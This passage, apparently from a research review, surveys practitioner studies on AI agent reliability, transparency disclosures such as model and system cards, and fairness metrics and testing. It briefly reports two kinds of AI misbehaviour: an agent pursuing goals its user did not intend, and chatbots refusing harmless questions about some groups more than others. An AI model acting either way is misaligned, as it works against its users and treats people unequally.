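Teams also make agents more reliable by limiting what they can do. Of 60 respondents, 68% allowed an agent at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% allowed fewer than five. Shorter tasks are less likely to fail. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and any failure ruins the task, a ten-step task succeeds about 90% of the time and a 50-step task about 61%. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One team's agent investigated software outages and wrote reports for engineers, but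 could not change the live system.

When respondents ranked their priorities in developing agents, 38% put "core technical performance" first, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. This supports the suspicion that surveys about ethics understate how much engineers care about reliability. However, the category also includes robustness and the ability to handle more users, so the 38% doesn't measure concern for reliability alone.

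Pan and colleagues recruited through their professional networks and events connected with Berkeley, and studied agents that had already reached users. They had no comparison group of failed projects, so they cannot show that human review and short tasks were the reason these agents succeeded. Models have improved since 2025, and teams may now let agents run for longer.

### Developers' trust in AI output

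Software developers who use AI coding tools are end users, but they can inspect and test the output in ways that most end users cannot. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, received 30,903 responses to its *Developer Survey 2026*. Of the 14,304 people who answered a question about trust in AI output, 48% said they trusted it when they could easily verify it. A further 6.6% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions, while 16% trusted it for many tasks but not for important work decisions. Another 16% trusted it only for low-risk tasks, and 12% did not trust it for most tasks.

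Stack Overflow adds up the answers that express some trust and describes the total, 87%, as a huge increase from the previous year's 31%. The comparison is unsound because the answer options changed. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) used a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust", on which 33% of respondents trusted the accuracy of AI output and 46% distrusted it. A developer who chose "somewhat distrust" in 2025 could choose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing her mind. The trust described in that second answer is also close to the opposite of Nguyen's unquestioning trust.

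Developers' habits are consistent with this caution. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know well, while only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Familiar code is easier to check, and a mistake in a live system does more harm. Checking still takes work. In 2025, 66% of respondents complained of AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said that debugging AI-generated code took more time.

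Our World in Data notes that Stack Overflow's respondents are not a random sample, because frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey. The figures may therefore not represent developers in general.

### What practitioners want from a robustness audit

A test shows how a system behaved under particular conditions. Auditors check whether tests and other evidence justify a stated claim, for example that an image classifier stays above a minimum accuracy when the images contain a given amount of noise. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) drew up 43 requirements for such audits from 74 earlier studies and asked practitioners to rate the requirements.

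The survey was sent to 1,720 people found on GitHub and LinkedIn. Of the 143 responses, 15 were discarded as inconsistent or meaningless. The remaining 128 people agreed or strongly agreed in 81% of their ratings. The table gives the three requirements with the most support, the two with the least, and four that relate to the measures above.

| An audit should ... | Share of 128 who agreed |
|---|---|
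| Fit the system's existing infrastructure | 88% |
| Check the quality of the test data | 88% |
| Document risks, evidence and conclusions | 87% |
| Repeat the assessment continuously or after changes | 84% |
| Use standard measures of robustness | 83% |
| Stress-test the model | 81% |
| Support explanation of the model's behaviour | 80% |
| Apply training methods that improve robustness | 73% |
| Involve stakeholders according to the risks they face | 72% |

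Respondents could endorse everything, as in the survey by Khan and colleagues, so the ratings show broad approval but are weak evidence of priorities. The sample was also young and inexperienced for a study of auditing, with 57% aged 18 to 24 and 40% having less than a year's experience of assessing robustness.

The written comments are more useful because they include objections. One respondent warned against "over-burdening low risk systems". Others thought a dashboard was optional, or that an audit could be valid without automated checks built into the development process. Two respondents noticed that the list left out models, data and cloud services supplied by other companies. Owotogbe and colleagues added a 44th requirement to cover these, but nobody has rated it. The omission would have mattered to the teams whose agents broke when a supplier upgraded its model.

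### Is reliability enough?

Good performance in enough tests may seem sufficient reason to trust a system. People trust many technologies that they cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain, and anaesthetists still do not fully understand how general anaesthetics work. The public also tends to prefer accuracy to interpretability when forced to choose. A long record of correct results is also more direct evidence that a system is reliable than an explanation of how it works.

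A common objection to relying on tests is that they cover only the conditions the testers tried. Thalidomide's makers sold it as a safe sedative in the late 1950s without testing its effects in pregnancy, and thousands of children were born with malformed limbs. Owotogbe and colleagues similarly point out that showing an AI system withstands one kind of change does not show that it withstands another. A respondent in their survey said that robustness is valid only for a specific context and time. Unlike a drug, whose chemistry stays the same after its trials, a language model can also be quickly replaced by its supplier after testing.

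Even good tests leave some uncertainty about rare failures. If a system passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a system handling 10,000 requests a day would fail about 30 times daily. This may be acceptable for film recommendations but not for drug doses.

Aviation supports the case for reliability less than it seems to. The US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe. Regulators therefore also examine the design, and the engineers who certify aircraft understand how they work, even though passengers don't. Rabanser and colleagues note that flight-critical software must behave deterministically. They want companies to set similar minimum standards before releasing an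 agent. They also warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user did not intend, so they treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient.

Relying on a track record is most justified when the task changes little, the tests resemble actual use, people notice mistakes quickly and each mistake does limited harm. A program that sorts incoming post may meet all these conditions, but the sepsis tool does not, because patients and hospital practices vary and a wrong dose can kill. Even when a system is highly reliable, it may be unclear who is responsible for its rare errors, and the system may still be unfair, since a loan model can apply an unfair rule consistently.

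Anyone who relies on a track record also needs to know what it covers. Patients can trust aspirin without knowing the chemistry because people other than the manufacturer have studied its effects and published the results. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model can trust it on the same basis only if the bank can find out which version the supplier tested, on which applicants, and when.

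## What do practitioners mean by transparency?

Practitioners use "transparency" for four kinds of disclosure: that AI is in use, how its developers built and tested the system, what data it learned from, and why it gave a particular output. To explain a single output, a company may need special techniques that depend on the type of model. For the other three, it mostly needs to write down and publish what it already knows.

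For *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), Smith, Chopra and colleagues surveyed 250 end users of generative AI, 94 builders (developers and product staff) and 56 people who make or advise on AI policy. All three groups cared most about accurate output and protection of personal data in an AI tool, though builders were more likely than end users to choose understanding how the tool works. Builders most often chose privacy as a main goal of transparency, followed by fairness. Disclosure alone achieves neither; for example, a bank could publish figures showing that its loan model wrongly rejects more women than men and go on using it. The respondents may have named what they want from AI in general, or they may expect openness to put pressure on companies.

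### Who needs to know what

A notice that AI is in use mainly helps end users and decision subjects. A loan applicant who learns that a model rejected her can ask for a person to review her case, and a reader who learns that a chatbot wrote a summary can check it against the original. The notice does not help anyone judge how good the system is, and people who choose to open a chatbot already know they are using AI. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, policy specialists were more likely than builders or end users to count knowing that an output is AI-generated among the two things that mattered most.

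Information about how developers built and tested a system matters most to auditors and the companies that deploy it. A bank can use it to check whether the supplier tested a credit-scoring model on self-employed applicants. If not, the bank can run that test itself or have a person review those applications. Builders want more of this information when they choose a model than when they use one. Smith and colleagues asked them to pick the three most useful features for judging a chatbot's answer to a low-stakes question, and 56% included at least one item such as audits, benchmarks or training data. When asked to choose between models for procurement, 77% did, and the share who wanted to know the limits on a model's use rose from 15% to 38%.

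Practitioners can use information about training data to check whether the data omits groups of people or contains hidden proxies. *AI Transparency in Practice*, a study for Mozilla (Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky, 2023), gives the example of a disease model that learns from hospital diagnoses and so misses communities that seldom seek care. It also points out that a home address can reveal ethnicity and wealth even if developers left both out of the data. Researchers need to know whether the training data included the test questions, which would inflate the model's scores. Writers need this information too, since they can't object to a company training on their books if they don't know about it.

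One document can hardly serve every audience. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) borrow a test from financial reporting, under which a company should disclose whatever could change the reader's decision. Benchmark results may help a customer choose between models but mean little to an investor, who needs to know what the risks are and which executive is responsible for them. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has drafted disclosure recommendations for companies, and Allison-Hope consults for it, so both have an interest in more formal reporting.

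### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Datasheets came first, and researchers then extended the idea to models and whole systems.

| Document | Subject | Typical contents | What a bank could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset | Why and how people collected the data, what it contains, how they cleaned and labelled it, suitable uses | Whether the data include self-employed applicants |
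| Model card | A trained model | Intended uses, test methods, results (ideally for separate groups), known limitations | Error rates for the kinds of applicants it serves |
| System card | A model together with its safeguards and other components | Capabilities, tests for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, filters and other protections | Which risks the supplier tested for, and what remains for the bank to handle |

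The names of these documents only loosely indicate what they contain. Google publishes "model cards" for its Gemini models, while OpenAI and Anthropic publish "system cards" that include much of the same information. Smith and colleagues cite an audit of more than 32,000 model cards that found the information uneven and often lacking.

Practitioners know these documents far better than end users do. In the same survey, 76% of builders but only 32% of end users knew of model cards, and 73% and 29% knew of system cards. Builders also reported more of the survey's 13 transparency features in the AI tools they used than end users did. Smith and colleagues see this as a sign of builders' power over what companies disclose. They also mention a simpler explanation, that builders know where to look. About 30% of all respondents could not say whether independent audits of their tool were available.

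### What a deploying company can learn from one card

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) studies whether outsiders can connect published tests with the models that companies serve. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from 2026, is more than 200 pages long and compares the model with earlier versions of Opus. According to the card, Anthropic ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, a fixed version of the model with its own identifier. A company that wants the model to answer customers' questions can therefore request the version that Anthropic tested by using this identifier instead of an alias, a convenience name that Anthropic redirects to newer versions over time.

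The company cannot confirm that the model answering its requests is the one described in the card, with the same instructions and filters, because it has only Anthropic's word for the identifier. Some of the results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Using the highest scores is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but it does not show how the released model behaves. The company still has to test the model on its own cases, because no general card can show how well a model will answer one company's customers.

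OpenAI's 40-page system card for GPT-5 does not identify which snapshot of the model OpenAI tested. It gives safety scores for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking", while customers request dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Of the nine model providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined, seven published numerical safety results, but only Anthropic named the tested snapshot, and none gave outsiders a way to verify it. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it changed through ten documented releases.

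One person scored the providers, using public documents and ordinary customer access, and a co-author checked the evidence. The study shows that customers could not tell whether a company served the same model it had tested, but not that any company secretly served a different one. The obstacle is probably not technical, since Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a fingerprint computed from its contents. A reliable version label may be more useful than another hundred pages of test results to teams like those Pan and colleagues interviewed, whose agents could break when they switched models.

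### Documentation in daily work

For the Mozilla study, Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky surveyed 52 builders and interviewed seven more. They used LinkedIn, GitHub and their own contacts to look for people who already worked on AI transparency. Only 19 respondents finished all 48 questions.

These builders ranked dashboards highly for clients and expert users such as doctors, but none of their organisations offered one. They often used model cards, which they ranked last. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky suggest that model cards persist because they are familiar and require only a simple description. Ten of the 14 who answered a question about reuse said their organisations did not yet tell clients the conditions for reusing a system in a new setting. Only one person commented on what decision subjects received, saying that such people generally cannot debug a system. Nobody reported giving information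 to watchdogs or the general public.

The comparison is rough, because 26 to 28 people answered the questions about current practice and only 4 to 19 answered those about recommendations. Ordinary teams probably disclosed even less, since everyone in the sample worked on transparency. The respondents' main reason for working on it was to debug models and make them more accurate, which explains why most of the information stayed with developers and clients. Legal compliance was among the least common reasons. In the study by Baldassarre and colleagues, by contrast, most practitioners wanted to avoid breaking the law, but they were asked about trustworthy AI as a whole, including privacy.

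Documentation has since become more routine. Deng and colleagues report that in studies up to 2022, teams often kept no records of this kind, and coworkers then struggled to interpret test results or explain a model's outputs. Studies from 2023 onwards more often describe designated staff who record evaluations and the failures that users report. At some companies, good documentation counts towards employees' performance targets. The studies had different participants, so some of the change may reflect who took part.

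Even in the recent studies, standards differ between teams, it is often unclear who is responsible for the documents, and practitioners struggle to keep them up to date when models change quickly. Some fear that documentation will become a compliance exercise. A team can fill in every heading of a model card after it has decided to release the model, when the card can no longer affect the decision. Writing down the intended uses and minimum test results beforehand would be more useful, because the team could then find that the model falls short of them.

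### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Foundation models are large, general models, such as language models, that other companies build products on. Researchers from Stanford and other universities have scored the developers of these models on openness since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scores 13 companies out of 100, with one point for each item of information they disclose. Of the 100 items, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources that go into a model, 30 concern the model and its tests, and 36 concern its use and effects.

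Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then dispute or add to the results, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

| Group | Companies, with some individual scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | IBM (95), Writer, AI21 Labs (66) | 78 |
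| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek (32), Meta (31), Alibaba (26) | 36 |
| Lowest | Mistral (18), Midjourney (14), xAI (14) | 15 |

The average score was 41. Companies earned about half the available points for information on use and effects, but only 27% for information on what went into the model. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so a buyer cannot rule out that a high benchmark score partly reflects memorised answers. Companies earn points for disclosing information, regardless of what it shows, so a company with a mediocre model can still score well.

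The average had been 58 in 2024, and the researchers titled their summary *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025). The size of the fall is hard to interpret because 55 of the 100 items were new, nine stayed the same, and the researchers made several others stricter. Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs had disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but no longer did, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to the project's official page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025).

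A company may also document one model much better than another. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 documentation questions drawn from the EU AI Act. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which anyone can download, received 31 of 42 points, while the average was 27. But OpenAI was only in the middle group in the index, which assessed it on its flagship model, o3. Making a model downloadable also does not guarantee that a company is open about everything else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released downloadable models and averaged 30 out of 100 in the index.

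### What disclosure costs

Practitioners worry that disclosure helps people cheat. One respondent in the Mozilla study, who worked on fraud detection, objected that an explanation "is also information about how we detect fraud". This risk comes mainly from disclosing detailed rules and explanations of single decisions. A bank can publish how often its fraud model raises false alarms, and tell customers how to appeal, without revealing which transactions trigger an alarm. Auditors can examine the withheld details confidentially.

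Builders also fear giving away trade secrets. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky reply that transparency requires descriptions of algorithms and data, not the algorithms and data themselves. But a precise description of training data can still help a competitor or give a copyright holder grounds to sue. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything in the index and stay in business, though a laboratory competing to build the strongest model may have more to lose. A better reply is that buyers seldom need to know how a model was built. They need test results, known limitations and a version number, which are much less useful to a competitor.

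Large developers have a weaker case than small teams for objecting that transparency takes too much effort. One company told Wan and colleagues that its staff were too busy to prepare a report, though the researchers allowed at least four weeks. Another said this kind of transparency did not suit companies that sell to businesses, yet the three highest-scoring companies all sell to businesses. Keeping documents current probably takes more work than writing them once. Teams can reduce that work by automatically recording the version and test results at each release.

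Disclosure can also give readers more information than they can use. One respondent in the Mozilla study doubted that decision subjects could ever process disclosures from every service that uses AI. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky suggest delegating the task, just as car buyers rely on regulators to assess crash safety. A 200-page system card can therefore be worth publishing even if hardly any customers read it, provided that someone with the expertise and authority to act on it does. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky warn that disclosure can otherwise shift responsibility onto the people affected, the way long privacy policies do.

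### Why disclosure can lower trust and still be useful

Disclosure lowers trust when it reveals a weakness. Suppose a bank believes that its loan model is 95% accurate for everyone, but a new model card shows 95% accuracy for salaried applicants and 75% for self-employed ones. The bank now trusts the model less, but its trust is better calibrated, and it can make better decisions by sending self-employed applicants to a loan officer.

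Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky cite research that found effective transparency made users more inclined to question a system's recommendations. They also cite evidence that people can come to trust AI simply because they receive a lot of information about it. A company that judges its disclosures by whether they increase trust would therefore favour long documents over informative ones. It would do better to check whether readers can tell when the system is likely to be wrong.

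Trust can fall for bad reasons too. A reader may dismiss an accurate summary because it is labeled as AI-generated, and a supplier that publishes its error rates may look worse than a rival that publishes none. The standard formats that Allison-Hope and Wallace recommend would help the supplier, since buyers would notice what the rival had left blank.

Users seem to want information that would sometimes lower their trust. When Smith and colleagues surveyed end users, indicators of a system's confidence in its answer had one of the largest gaps between importance and perceived availability.

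## How do practitioners judge whether a system is fair?

Practitioners who formally test fairness use metrics that compare groups of people. Many others never measure fairness directly. They check that the training data is balanced, or take high overall accuracy as a sign that the model is fair. For chatbots, some teams change a detail in a question, such as the user's religion, and compare the answers.

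A model can pass one fairness metric and fail another on the same data, so even careful testers have to decide which comparison matters most.

### Three fairness metrics and why they conflict

Suppose a hospital uses a model to flag patients for a biopsy. The model screens 1,000 older patients, of whom 500 have the disease, and 1,000 younger patients, of whom 200 have it. A group's base rate is the share of its patients who have the disease, which is 50% for the older group and 20% for the younger group.

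True positives (TP) are ill patients the model flags, and false negatives (FN) are ill patients it does not flag. False positives (FP) are healthy patients it flags, and true negatives (TN) are healthy patients it does not flag. Three common metrics use these counts.

| Metric | What must be the same in both groups | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates (statistical parity) | The share of all patients flagged | (TP + FP) ÷ all patients |
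| Equal true-positive rates (equal opportunity) | The share of ill patients flagged | TP ÷ (TP + FN) |
| Equal precision (predictive parity) | The share of flagged patients who are ill | TP ÷ (TP + FP) |

Say the model finds 80% of the ill patients in each group, and 80% of the patients it flags in each group are ill.

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged (TP) | 400 | 160 |
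| Ill and missed (FN) | 100 | 40 |
| Healthy and flagged (FP) | 100 | 40 |
| Healthy and left alone (TN) | 400 | 760 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate, FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 20% | 5% |

The model has the same true-positive rate and precision for older and younger patients. But it flags older patients two and a half times as often, and healthy older patients are four times as likely as healthy younger ones to have an unnecessary biopsy.

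When base rates differ between groups, no adjustment can make selection rates, true-positive rates and precision all equal. A group's selection rate is its base rate times its true-positive rate, divided by its precision. If both groups have the same true-positive rate and precision, their selection rates must differ in the same ratio as their base rates. If the hospital keeps the total at 700 flags but requires 350 for each group, it will miss at least 150 ill older patients and flag at least 150 healthy younger ones, however good the model is.

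Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a similar equation for the false-positive rate, where p is the base rate:

False-positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × true-positive rate

This gives a false-positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for older patients and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, for younger patients. The hospital could equalise the rates by flagging another 120 healthy younger patients, but precision in that group would fall to 50% and nobody would benefit. It could instead raise the threshold for flagging older patients, but would then probably miss more who are ill. As *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) explains, precision and both error rates can all be equal across groups only if the groups have the same base rate or the model separates cases from non-cases perfectly. Even a perfect model would flag 50% of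 the older patients and 20% of the younger ones.

This conflict was behind a dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally precise for both groups. Chouldechova analysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants and found support for both claims. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so equal precision meant that error rates had to differ.

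People disagree about which fairness metric to relax when metrics conflict. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that unequal false-positive rates are not unfair in themselves. A group with a higher base rate usually also contains more people who resemble true cases but aren't, so a model that applies the same standard to everyone will wrongly flag more people in that group. The paper adds that reoffending rates differ far more between men and women than between racial groups. A court that required equal false-positive rates by race would therefore have to say whether it also required them by sex.

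Chouldechova considers how predictions affect people. Suppose a high-risk rating adds a year to a sentence, and the false-positive rate is 20% in one group and 5% in another. People who would not have reoffended then serve an average of 2.4 extra months in the first group and 0.6 in the second, so false positives matter a great deal when a flag leads to punishment. In disease screening, missing an ill patient is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary test, so equal true-positive rates matter more. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates suitable for hiring or university admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) offers a flowchart for choosing a metric by context and applies it to reoffending, CV screening and political spam filters.

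The base rates may also be wrong. Courts record reoffending only when the police catch someone, so if officers watch one group more closely, its recorded rate will be too high. A model could then appear equally precise for each group when it isn't.

### What practitioners mean by fairness

For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos interviewed 26 practitioners whose work covered 23 countries. They recruited through LinkedIn and their own contacts. The participants had six months to 18 years of experience, with an average of about four and a half years, and worked in fields such as banking, telecommunications, health care and computer vision.

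Participants defined fairness in three main ways. Some meant balanced, accurate and representative data. Others meant a model whose decisions do not depend on sensitive attributes such as gender, or one that works equally well everywhere. A few described an ethical duty to be honest and accountable throughout development. One of them, a software developer, said "I don't have a quantification for it".

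Many participants at first confused fairness with accuracy. A researcher who worked on Covid-19 data said that if accuracy is above 80%, "then the model is fair". The biopsy model, with 86% accuracy, would pass this test even if all its mistakes fell on one group. Another participant said he had never heard of fairness, then gave a reasonable definition after some guidance. Boufaied and colleagues say participants' understanding became more nuanced during the interviews, but the interviewers' hints may explain part of the improvement. The researchers acknowledge that they may have steered participants towards their own assumptions.

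Fairness concerns usually came up early, when participants examined their data. An engineer in Ecuador found that a model trained on American images often failed to recognise people with dark skin, so her company set up its own team to collect and label pictures. A data scientist had too few customers with very high incomes to model them, so treated them as outliers. Participants responded by adding examples, cleaning labels or balancing the classes, often after talking to clients or subject experts.

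These steps are sensible, but balanced data does not guarantee fair results. The hospital in the example screened 1,000 patients from each group, and the false-positive rates still differed by a factor of four. Some participants worked on wireless communication or satellite images, and for satellite images "balance" may mean having enough pictures of each kind of terrain. Their definitions suit that work but would not help anyone test a loan model for fairness.

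Few of the 26 participants measured fairness between groups. A data science manager used several metrics, including equal selection rates, broke down results by gender, age and region, and put fairness on the agenda of planning meetings. Boufaied and colleagues list another participant as using explicit metrics, but she described hers as "equal opportunity of all demographic parity", which conflates equal true-positive rates with equal selection rates. Others relied on accuracy or another overall score, or had no metric at all. Ten participants reported no formal technique for promoting fairness, and six said their organisations did not document fairness requirements.

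When fairness competed with other goals, participants most often put the model's performance first. Some put deadlines first, and one put usability first. Features the client had requested also tended to come before fairness. One researcher called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake", and the data science manager said that other goals came first unless fairness was an explicit product requirement. A computer vision engineer would deliver on time but tell the customer which fairness problems remained. A few participants said they would instead extend a deadline to deal with fairness.

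Boufaied and colleagues say that "most" participants left fairness out of such decisions, but they identify only ten of the 26, and they also list two of those ten as willing to negotiate. The sample is too small and mixed to show how common these views are, and many of the countries had only one participant. The interviews are better evidence of why fairness loses out to other priorities. Several participants had no agreed definition or metric for fairness, so they had no number to weigh against an accuracy score or a delivery date.

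### Fairness testing since 2023

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 industry studies. In the studies up to 2022, many practitioners had never tested for fairness. Those who had were often acting on their own initiative or responding to a public scandal. Some discovered bias by chance, and others began testing after an informal chat with colleagues. Even in finance, human resources and health care, companies might require fairness testing without assigning anyone qualified to do it.

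Since 2023, more practitioners have reported established procedures for judging fairness. Some teams have their own series of tests, and some consider who might be harmed while they are still deciding what the model should predict. User researchers now report problems that a metric would miss. Practitioners also use fairness toolkits more often. These are free code libraries, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360, that calculate metrics and adjust models.

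The interviews by Boufaied and colleagues suggest that this change has been uneven. Some recent studies in the review concern fairness specialists, mostly in the United States and Europe, while Boufaied and colleagues interviewed general AI staff and researchers, many of them in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Deng and colleagues report that start-ups find it harder than large technology companies to support fairness work. Fairness testing is probably now routine in some large companies but still improvised in many other places.

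### Two common mistakes

Some practitioners run every metric in a toolkit without knowing what each one means, then use the results to argue that the model is fair. Deng and colleagues take this finding from *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), for which Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners as they worked through a model-building task. Participants who did not know the toolkits did one task, had a tutorial on Fairlearn or AIF360, and then did another task. The toolkits made participants more aware of fairness metrics and more likely to use them, but did not lead them to think more about other harms or whether the model should be built at all. The toolkits could also encourage a box-ticking attitude.

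Running every metric is a mistake because some will conflict when base rates differ. On the biopsy model, a toolkit would report two equal rates and two unequal ones. A team that wanted to release the model could quote the equal rates, and a critic could quote the others. Teams can prevent this by choosing the metric before they see the results and writing down why they chose it.

Other practitioners delete the sensitive attribute and assume that the bias is gone. In an earlier study led by Deng, *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), 11 practitioners thought aloud while analysing data about school students. Nine assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute. Seven of the nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such attributes, without considering whether other features might stand in for them.

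Deleting sex from the data fails to make a model fair partly because other features act as proxies for it. If managers used to promote fewer women, a model trained on their decisions can learn to score people lower for career breaks or part-time work, which are more common among women. It then reproduces much of the old pattern even though its data doesn't record anyone's sex. Deleting the proxies too is seldom practical, because many useful features are weakly related to sex and a model can combine them.

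Removing an attribute can also make predictions worse for the group that the removal was meant to protect. Suppose that 60% of older patients and 20% of younger patients with a certain scan result are ill, and the hospital orders a biopsy when the risk is above 50%. A model that uses age flags the older patients. If the groups are the same size, a model without age estimates a 40% risk for everyone with that result, so it flags none of them, including the older patients who are ill.

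A team that deletes an attribute such as gender from its records can no longer compare the groups it defines. The team can instead keep the attribute for testing and leave it out of the model's inputs. Deletion does sometimes help. One engineer interviewed by Boufaied and colleagues said that his team had removed city and gender and found the model fairer without them. The team was right to compare the two versions, because it could not have known the result in advance.

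The toolkits can lead practitioners to choose a less suitable prediction task. Seven participants in the 2022 study set out to predict a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to predicting a category because the toolkits supported that better. A school that needs to know how far a student has fallen behind would learn less from a model that predicts only a pass or a fail.

### What changes for generative systems

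A hospital can eventually find out which patients were ill, and it knows their ages. A company that runs a chatbot usually has no single right answer to compare a reply with, so it can't count true and false positives, and it often doesn't know which groups its users belong to. If someone asks for a story about a nurse, an unfair answer might affect the user, nurses in general or anyone who later reads the story. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners struggle to say what a fair output would be when a model can produce almost anything and it is unclear who is affected.

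*Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) recommends answering three questions before choosing a test: which harm or benefit matters, who might receive it, and which differences between people would justify unequal treatment. For a tool that drafts job applications, the benefit might be a persuasive letter for the applicant. Work experience could justify a stronger letter, but a foreign-sounding name could not. The answers depend on values, so two careful teams may test for different things.

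A common test uses pairs of prompts that are identical except for a detail indicating a person's group. A chatbot developer whom Boufaied and colleagues interviewed asked the same question once as a Christian user and once as a Muslim user, and considered the chatbot fair if the results were equal. Because the chatbot's behaviour varied, her team reworded the questions many times, then picked the wordings that made it least sensitive to attributes such as religion. This may be a good way to choose instructions for a product, but as a test it would make the chatbot look fairer than it is, since real users will not stick to those wordings.

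Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, measured how much the wording of prompts matters. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. The prompts asked for a description of a job applicant, a continuation of a story, notes on a workplace incident or a personnel memo. They varied the phrasing and the randomness settings, collected 3,200 texts, and counted how many contained words associated with stereotypes.

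| Type of prompt | Share of texts with stereotype words, in the worst-affected group |
|---|---|
| Story continuation | 23% |
| Workplace incident | 13% |
| Job applicant | 6.5% |
| Personnel memo | 4% |

An auditor using a 5% threshold for stereotype words would fail the model for all four groups when testing with stories and for none when testing with memos. Repeating identical prompts with different random seeds also moved the worst group's rate between 9.4% and 12.5%, so chance alone could decide a close case. A high rate for all four groups shows that stereotype words are common, but not that the model treats one group worse than another. When the researchers combined all the prompts, the four groups' rates were nearly identical. Counting words is also crude, since a story may mention a stereotype in order to reject it.

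Teams also need to compare how often a system refuses to answer questions about different groups. A chatbot that declines harmless questions about one religion but answers them about another is unfair even if nothing it writes is offensive. Vladimirova and colleagues say that many audits discard refusals as missing data. They found almost no refusals in their own test, but cite Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), who found that refusal rates differed by gender, nationality, religion and sexual orientation.

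Vladimirova and colleagues propose making results comparable with a "Fairness Card" that records the prompts, groups, settings, scoring method and treatment of refusals. They concede that a company could still choose prompts that make its system look good, and critics may reasonably fear that the card would be one more formality. It would at least let a buyer notice that a supplier had tested its system on memos but not on stories. Current reports often lack this information. According to Vladimirova and colleagues, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-5 mentions a test on BBQ, a public set of questions for detecting bias, while DeepSeek's report on its third-generation model says little or nothing about bias.

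Practitioners often avoid public tests like BBQ. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), Harvey, Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 people who evaluate language-model systems for representational harms, such as demeaning a social group or failing to recognise that it exists. All 12 had run into problems that kept them from using public tests, and no more than two of them used any one test. Participants found mislabelled examples and vague definitions, and half worried that a model might have seen public data in training. All of them had rejected tests that did not fit their product. Someone who evaluates a workplace assistant, for instance, needs to know how it discusses colleagues, which a general list of racial stereotypes will not show.

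Many therefore wrote their own tests using company data. One participant's organisation preferred a small set of cases that a system must pass before every release, as in software engineering, which the participant called "the 30 cases that should not fail". Such a set is good for checking that an old problem has not returned but poor at finding new ones. If a system produced a stereotype in 5% of conversations, it would still pass 30 randomly chosen cases about a fifth of the time. Outsiders also cannot check private tests or compare them between companies.

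Some of the practitioners Harvey and colleagues interviewed gave low priority to measuring harms they did not know how to fix, so a team's results may leave out the problems that are hardest to fix. The sample probably overstates the difficulties with public tests, because people who had struggled with them had more reason to take part. The researchers sent unsolicited emails to 73 practitioners and interviewed only one of them.

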